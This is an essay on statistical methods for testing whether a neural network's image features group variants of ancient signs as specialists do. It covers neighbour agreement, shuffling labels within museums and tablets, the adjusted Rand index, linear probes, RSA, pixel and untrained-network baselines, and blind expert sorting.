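Context added 6.7 to 10 points, with similar gains in networks already trained to match human judgements. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers then converted these choices into odd-one-out triplets, each made of the two chosen images and one unchosen image, and counted the unchosen image as the odd one out. The team acknowledges that this assumes two images that both resemble a third also resemble each other. Participants were also judging likeness to the central image, so a model that ignored it was at a large disadvantage. The gain therefore shows that context matters in this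 task, but probably overstates how much it would matter in an ordinary odd-one-out task.

The model doesn't account for asymmetry either, since its similarity from A to B still equals that from B to A. Born and colleagues leave tasks with a fixed reference image for later work.

A palaeographer's judgement of likeness depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. Two examples of UD may look alike to someone reading a contract and quite different to someone trying to identify the scribe. A single set of expert judgements can therefore test a network only for the purpose the experts had in mind, and researchers should tell the experts what that purpose is.

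### From everyday objects to variants of one sign

People's choices in THINGS mostly reflect broad categories such as animals, food and tools, because three randomly chosen photographs usually show very different things. Variants of a sign all belong to one category, so they lack the category differences that account for most of the agreement on THINGS.

Two networks can have the same THINGS score but give different results for which image is most like a given one, the question a palaeographer cares about most. In the 2023 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues rescaled a CLIP network in two ways, once to fit human choices as closely as possible and once with an added penalty for disturbing the network's existing neighbours. Both versions matched human choices about equally often, 60.1 per cent of the time. But across 50,000 photographs, the first kept the original nearest neighbour for only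 12.2 per cent of images and the second for 76.3 per cent, so the two versions had different nearest neighbours for most images.

The 2024 study tested finer distinctions directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, with three kinds of triplet. They tested several networks before and after further training on judgements simulated by a model fitted to THINGS:

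| Images in the triplet | Agreement among people | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| From within one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| On both sides of a category boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

Networks and people agree most when the odd one out belongs to a different category from the other two, a difference that classifiers also learn to detect. Within a category, most of the networks scored below 58 per cent before the extra training on judgements about everyday objects. The best network, an early version of DINO, scored 62.9 per cent and did not improve with the training. The training thus helps with fine distinctions, but less than with broad ones.

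*Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes agreement more favourably, as uniformly high across networks on fine-grained comparisons. The two studies probably mean different things by "fine-grained". *Capability ≠ Interpretability* includes NIGHTS, a dataset concerned with lower-level visual similarity, among its fine-grained datasets. In the Levels study, people judged different members of one category and could draw on what they knew about them. Variants of a sign have something in common with both cases, since they belong to one category but specialists compare their shapes.

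A network can also match human judgements well on one kind of likeness and less well on another. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, DINOv2 was the best of the image networks at judging colour similarity but average at picking the odd one out by meaning. CLIP was the best at meaning and unremarkable at colour.

Of these materials, the rocks are the most similar to sign variants, because people compared them by appearance and many of the types look alike. However, lightness was one of the dimensions on which networks matched people well. It is a real property of a rock, but in a photograph of a clay tablet it may depend mostly on the lighting. A network could therefore match people well on rocks by using information that would be misleading for signs.

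Specialists' judgements of the signs would be much stronger evidence than any of these results, and some could be collected quickly. Twenty examples of one sign form 1,140 triplets. A specialist who spent ten seconds on each triplet could judge 400 in a little over an hour, enough to estimate a network's score to within about five points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, because the same 20 examples appear in many of the triplets.

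## How can the match be tested in the features themselves?

Once specialists have labelled, sorted or rated a set of signs, researchers can compare those judgements with the features without using a projection. The share of nearest neighbours with the same variant, the adjusted Rand index and the accuracy of a linear classifier all need expert labels. The silhouette score can also use these labels, if researchers calculate it from the features. Representational similarity analysis compares two tables of dissimilarities, so it can also use graded judgements such as ratings.

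A network that responds only to the museum can score well on all of these measures. Each score therefore needs a baseline computed from the museum, the tablet or the raw image alone.

### Counting neighbours of the same variant

Neighbour agreement is the share of each image's nearest neighbours that have its variant, averaged over all images:

N = (1/n) × Σᵢ (sᵢ / k)

Here n is the number of images, k is the number of neighbours considered, and sᵢ is how many of image i's neighbours share its variant. If the features had nothing to do with the variants, the expected score would be

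Σᵥ nᵥ(nᵥ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where nᵥ is the number of images of variant v. For two variants with 40 images each, this is 39/79, or 49 per cent. For 95 plain 7s and 5 crossed ones it is 90 per cent, so when one form is rare, researchers should calculate the score for each variant separately and then average. They should also keep k small. Each of the five crossed 7s has only four possible partners, so with k = 10 even a perfect network would score 40 per cent on them.

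A result at one value of k may not hold at others. De Jong and colleagues ranked each image's neighbours by closeness and plotted, at each rank, how often the neighbour had the same cancer type and how often it came from the same medical centre. In every model except Virchow2, neighbours at every rank up to 200 shared the image's centre more often than its cancer type.

A palaeographer can use neighbour agreement to judge whether the closest matches to a sign will usually have the same form. Neither this measure nor a printed sign list can distinguish the imaginary matching network from the misordering one.

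### What the museum alone would score

In an invented example, variant A of a sign has 36 images from museum 1 and 4 from museum 2, and variant B has 4 from museum 1 and 36 from museum 2. The network's features record only the museum, plus a little random noise that breaks ties.

An image's neighbours are then a random selection of the other 39 images from its museum. For an A in museum 1, 35 of those 39 are also A. For an A in museum 2, only 3 are. The average for variant A is

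(36 × 35/39 + 4 × 3/39) / 40 = 0.815

and B gives the same figure. So 82 per cent of neighbours share the variant, against 49 per cent expected by simple chance, although the network has registered nothing about the writing.

Shuffling the variant labels within each museum shows the error. The researcher randomly reassigns museum 1's 40 labels among its 40 images, does the same for museum 2, and recalculates the score. Museum 1 still has 36 A labels and 4 B labels, so the shuffled scores average 82 per cent, and the real labels score no higher. If the features also separated the forms within each museum, the real labels would score 100 per cent with k = 3, while the shuffled ones would still average 82.

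Researchers usually repeat the shuffle hundreds of times and report

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

A small p means the museum's mix of variants is unlikely to explain the score. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, tested this kind of shuffling on simulated patients. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In one simulation, a classifier reached an AUC of about 0.75 purely because of the confounder, and p was 0.59. In another, where the disease also affected the features, the shuffled scores were close to 0.9, but the real score was about 0.98 and p was below 0.0001.

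The shuffled average generally can't be treated as the museum's contribution, as *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) showed. Chaibub Neto had proposed treating it that way in 2018. In the example of the invented museums, suppose the features record only the form of the sign and nothing about the museum. Neighbours then always share the form, and because most As are in museum 1 and most Bs in museum 2, 82 per cent of neighbours also share the museum. After shuffling, two images from the same museum have the same label 82 per cent of the time, and two from different museums 18 per cent of the time. The shuffled average is therefore 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 70 per cent, which is far above 49 per cent even though the museum contributed nothing.

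A change in p is no better as a measure of the museum's influence. In data on 436 people from several imaging sites, *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) reports somewhat smaller p-values for two methods after shuffling within sites, though none below 0.05. The paper warns against using this change to judge whether differences between sites had been hiding an effect of the diagnosis.

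Researchers can also ignore all neighbours from an image's own museum. In the example, features that record only the museum would then score 18 per cent, and those that record the form would score close to 100. The right baseline is 18 per cent rather than 50, because only 4 of the 40 remaining candidates for an A in museum 1 are also As.

In *MorphoHELM*, Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026) applied such exclusions to microscope images of cells treated with drugs or with certain genes switched off. They excluded neighbours from the same experimental batch, then neighbours from the same institution. With the second exclusion, when they looked for drugs that work in the same way, every method found significant matches for fewer than 5 per cent of samples, the level they would expect from chance. They also note that reported accuracy on an older benchmark, RxRx1, fell from over 80 per cent to around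 40 per cent when a later version held out whole batches.

Shuffling within museums cannot correct for anything the team failed to record. If a museum changed its camera halfway through, the team has to shuffle within each combination of museum and camera. If each museum holds only one variant, every shuffle reproduces the original labels and p is always 1.

### Signs from the same tablet

A shared tablet can inflate the score even more than a shared museum. Suppose each tablet in the invented example has four of the signs, all in the same form. Museum 1 then has nine tablets with variant A and one with variant B, and museum 2 has one with variant A and nine with variant B. With k = 3, a network that recognises tablets but not forms scores 100 per cent, because every neighbour comes from the image's own tablet. Shuffling individual signs within each museum gives only about 82 per cent, so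 the network appears to pass.

To prevent this, the researcher should exclude neighbours from the same tablet, which lowers this network's score to about 47 per cent, and shuffle the labels of whole tablets. The 80 images amount to only 20 independent pieces of evidence, one per tablet, and only two of the tablets break the link between form and museum. There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to place the odd tablet in each museum, so even a perfect result cannot give a p-value below 0.01.

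In *Leakage-Safe Machine Learning for Hydrogen Embrittlement Detection in 316L Stainless Steel*, Awais, Yaseen and colleagues (2026) did this with a sample as small as many palaeographers have. They tried to tell hydrogen-treated steel from untreated steel using 31 microscope images from 14 regions. They trained on 13 regions and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every region. The best of six methods had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of 0.79. They then shuffled the labels of whole regions 500 times and reran the entire procedure each time. Three shuffles did at least as well, so p was 4/501, or 0.008.

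That figure is a little too low, because Awais and colleagues first picked the best of the six methods on the same images. A crude correction, multiplying by six, gives about 0.05. Holding out regions would also not help if all the treated regions came from one piece of steel photographed in one session. The unit to hold out is the largest group of images that share something irrelevant, such as the piece of steel or the session.

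When a tablet contains several forms, it is better to shuffle the labels within each tablet. The scribe, the clay and usually the photograph then stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between real and shuffled labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports an equivalent test on recordings of brain activity. A classifier tested on people it had not been trained on scored 0.793, and shuffling the labels within each person lowered the average score to 0.502. None of 100 shuffles reached the real score, so p was 1/101. Old Babylonian scribes sometimes varied a sign within one text, so some tablets should allow this test.

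### Comparing computed clusters with expert groups

The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of dividing the same images into groups. It needs no names for the groups, so it suits free sorting, and it can compare one expert's piles with another's as easily as with a network's clusters. The researcher runs a clustering algorithm on the features and counts pairs of images:

ARI = (S − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E), where E = PQ/T

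S is the number of pairs together in both divisions, P the number together in the clusters, Q the number together in the expert's groups, and T the total number of pairs. E is the value of S expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical divisions, about 0 for unrelated ones, and negative for divisions that agree less than expected by chance.

If the features record only the museum, the two clusters are the two museums. Of the 3,160 pairs, 1,560 share a museum, 1,560 share a variant and 1,272 share both. E is about 770, so the index is (1,272 − 770) / (1,560 − 770), or 0.64. Shuffling within museums again gives exactly the same index.

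The index depends on the algorithm and the number of clusters. If a network separated A from B perfectly but also split A into two halves of 20, perhaps because of a real difference the expert had not recorded, the index would be only 0.75, not far above the score for recognising museums. It is safer to fix the number of clusters in advance or report the index for a range of cluster numbers, as Born and colleagues did with the V-measure. For Cypriot Greek they used an algorithm that can leave images unclustered, and they scored only the clustered images. A team that does this should report how many signs it left out, because those are probably the difficult ones.

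Very small groups make clustering scores unreliable. Hayir and colleagues examined an earlier comparison that could have over 80,000 clusters, some with only two samples. When they shuffled the treatment labels but kept the batch structure, the gaps between methods stayed the same, so they had nothing to do with biology. For a sign with many forms and two or three examples of each, neighbour agreement is a better choice.

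### Training a classifier to name the variant

A linear classifier calculates a weighted sum of the features,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and names variant A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Training chooses the weights and b from labelled examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this method, which researchers have mostly used to find out what language models register about grammar.

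Only accuracy on held-out tablets counts. A penalty on large weights helps the classifier work on new signs, and any preparatory step such as PCA should use the training tablets alone. The shuffling test requires retraining the classifier after every shuffle.

Another safeguard is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the researcher trains the same kind of classifier on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels to get a difference called selectivity. For signs, one could give each tablet a random label, train the classifier on some of each tablet's signs and test it on the rest. Accuracy above chance would mean that the classifier can recognise tablets.

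*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines the control task with shuffling inside groups. Its classifiers predicted success from a language model's internal state partway through the model's reasoning, and could have scored well by detecting how far along the state was. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real classifiers beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

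A classifier can succeed even if the network does not group signs by form, as with the collapsed 7s. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that had learned to output two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. Its outputs for both were perfect on new data. But the simple property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the features and the complicated one for about 5 per cent, so measures based on distance would mostly reflect the simple property.

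A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls it weak evidence that the property is absent, because it shows only that a weighted sum of the features at one layer does not reveal the property. Another layer, a more flexible classifier or more examples might reveal it.

### Comparing two tables of dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is the measure for graded judgements. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe its use in neuroscience, where it lets researchers compare a brain region with a computer model without matching individual neurons to individual features. For signs, the researcher makes one table with the expert's dissimilarity for every pair of images and another with the distance between their features, then correlates the two. Usually this is a rank correlation, because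 a rating of 8 need not mean twice the difference of a rating of 4:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two tables. This version of the formula assumes that there are no ties. Suppose a specialist rates the dissimilarity of the three 7s from 1 to 9:

| Pair | Specialist | Matching network | Misordering network |
|---|---|---|---|
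| Plain and flagged | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Flagged and crossed | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain and crossed | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The matching network puts the pairs in the same order as the specialist, so ρ is 1. The misordering network reverses that order, so the rank differences are 2, 0 and 2, and ρ is 1 − 48/24, or −1. For the merging network, all the distances are 0, so there is no order to correlate.

Three pairs are far too few for a test. With more images, the researcher can find a p-value by shuffling the image names in one table, so that each image's whole row and column move together. Shuffling single cells would be wrong because pairs that share an image are related. The researcher should again shuffle names only within a museum, and should leave pairs from the same tablet out of both tables. If there are enough signs, calculating ρ within one museum at a time is simpler.

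Even a high ρ can arise when the network and the expert rely on different features. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) compared two artificial systems, one based on Euclidean distance and the other on cosine similarity. For an invented set of birds and bicycles, the two systems' tables were highly correlated because items that were far apart also lay in different directions. For a set of dogs and aeroplanes, the same systems produced tables with a low correlation. Similarly, a network that responds to lighting could match an expert who looks at wedges if differently written signs are also differently lit. Testing a second set of signs, in which lighting does not vary with the wedges, would reveal this.

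The result may also differ between copies of a network that work equally well. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) constructed a small network with four features that respond to directions on a circle. Rotating all four preferred directions together did not affect how well the direction could be recovered from the features, but the similarity between two directions at right angles varied from 0 to 0.5. This is a real difference in likeness, so a team should train several copies of its classifier and report the range of ρ.

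A team that wants to generalise beyond the signs and experts it tested must also account for the uncertainty from sampling both. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) provides methods for resampling both at once. Avitan and Golan note that in this work, the researchers could distinguish brain areas in realistic data without first fitting the features to the judgements, which is another reason to start with unchanged features.

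The invented museums mislead all the measures, if the expert's table for RSA simply has 0 for the same variant and 1 for different variants:

| Measure | Features that record only the museum | Labels shuffled freely | Labels shuffled within museums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement | 82% | 49% | 82% |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Linear classifier | 90% | About 50% | 90% |
| RSA | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

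### Pixels and untrained networks

If the real labels fit the features better than the shuffled ones do, the features do reflect the variant, but not necessarily because of training. Konrad separated owls with one-stroke bodies from those with two-stroke bodies using only the pixels, so a sign classifier that also separates them may not have learned anything a palaeographer would recognise as skill.

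The remedy is to repeat every measure on simpler descriptions of the same images. To use raw pixels, the researcher crops the signs, scales them to the same size and treats the brightness values as features. Born and colleagues clustered raw pixels this way. All four of their networks gave better clusters than the pixels on handwritten English, but one network did not on printed Japanese when the number of clusters equalled the true number of characters.

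Hayir and colleagues included an untrained network, with the same design as the classifier but random weights, as a lower bound. Such a network can still score well above chance, because similar pictures tend to produce similar features whatever the weights are. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes how this makes two untrained networks appear similar. After a correction for the similarity of the images themselves, the score for two untrained networks was 0.43, much lower than the score for a trained network and a further-trained copy of it.

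Texture measures are a useful third baseline. In the steel study, a 26-number summary of local texture reached 0.79, while a small neural network trained on the images reached 0.67 and features from another network, trained without labels, reached 0.56. Hayir and colleagues also found that no neural network beat traditional hand-designed measurements in every setting. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, show how texture can be mistaken for something more meaningful. By testing one part of their network on a much wider range of photographs, they found that it responded more strongly to grainy detail. It had first seemed to specialise in deer because the deer pictures shared that detail.

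### Blind reading by several experts

People who make a plot know which museum each sign came from and usually know what they hope to see. Born and colleagues supported one merger that their network proposed for proto-Elamite by pointing out that both signs look like a plant sprouting from a field and that both occur in texts with the "yoke" sign and apparent amounts of grain. The link may well be real, but specialists looking for a connection can often find one. Mixing in pairs that no network had proposed would have shown how often this happens.

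In a fairer procedure, several palaeographers sort the images separately before anyone has seen a cluster, without knowing the museum, the date or one another's answers. The adjusted Rand index between each pair of experts then gives a rough noise ceiling for the network. If the experts score 0.7 with one another and the network scores 0.65 with them, its agreement with them is close to their own. If the experts score only 0.2 with one another, they have no common grouping for the network to match.

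An expert can also test the clusters blind. The clusters should come from the features, not from a plot. The researcher takes five signs from one cluster and one from another, all from the same museum but from different tablets, and asks the expert which sign is written differently. A guess would be right one time in six. In 30 trials, guessing gives 5 correct answers on average, and 10 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Some trials should use the experts' own groups, to show how well anyone can do the task.

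Specialists may recognise a famous tablet or a museum's style of photography. Drawings would hide both, but the bee study showed that a copyist or a scanner can easily introduce artefacts. If the team uses drawings, one person should make all of them without knowing the clusters.

### An order of work for a small project

Suppose a team has a few hundred examples of one sign and wants to test whether its classifier groups the variants as specialists do.

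1. Write down the variants, the layer, the distance measure, the value of k and the main score before calculating anything. Count the examples of each variant by museum and tablet. If no museum has more than one variant, the claim is untestable until the team obtains more images.
2. Have at least three experts sort the signs blind, and ask them to rate or compare some of them for likeness. Strong disagreement among the experts counts against any claim that the network groups signs "as specialists do".
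3. Calculate features only for tablets that the classifier was not trained on, and do the same with pixels and an untrained network.
4. Measure neighbour agreement without neighbours from the same tablet, and shuffle labels within museums, by whole tablets where each has one form. A score within the usual range of the shuffled ones counts against the claim, however far it is above simple chance. With very few tablets, it may only mean that the sample is too small.
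5. Compare the score with the baselines. If pixels do as well, the signs may still group by form, but the team cannot credit the classifier's training.
6. Train a linear classifier and test it on held-out tablets. Success here after failure at step 4 counts against the claim, because the features contain the form but do not group signs by it. Failure at both steps makes it more likely that the network has lost the distinction.
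7. Compare the experts' graded judgements with the feature distances using RSA, within each museum. A correlation near zero or below it counts against a human-like sense of likeness, even if every variant forms a clean group.
8. Cluster the features and run the blind test with the odd sign. If experts find the odd sign no more often than by guessing, although they can do so in trials made from their own groups, the clusters do not follow a difference in writing that they can see.
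9. Draw the t-SNE plot, coloured once by variant and once by museum. By now it can no longer influence the choice of variants, layer or k. If it shows tidy clusters after the signs have failed at step 4, the team should report the failure and treat the clusters as something to explain.
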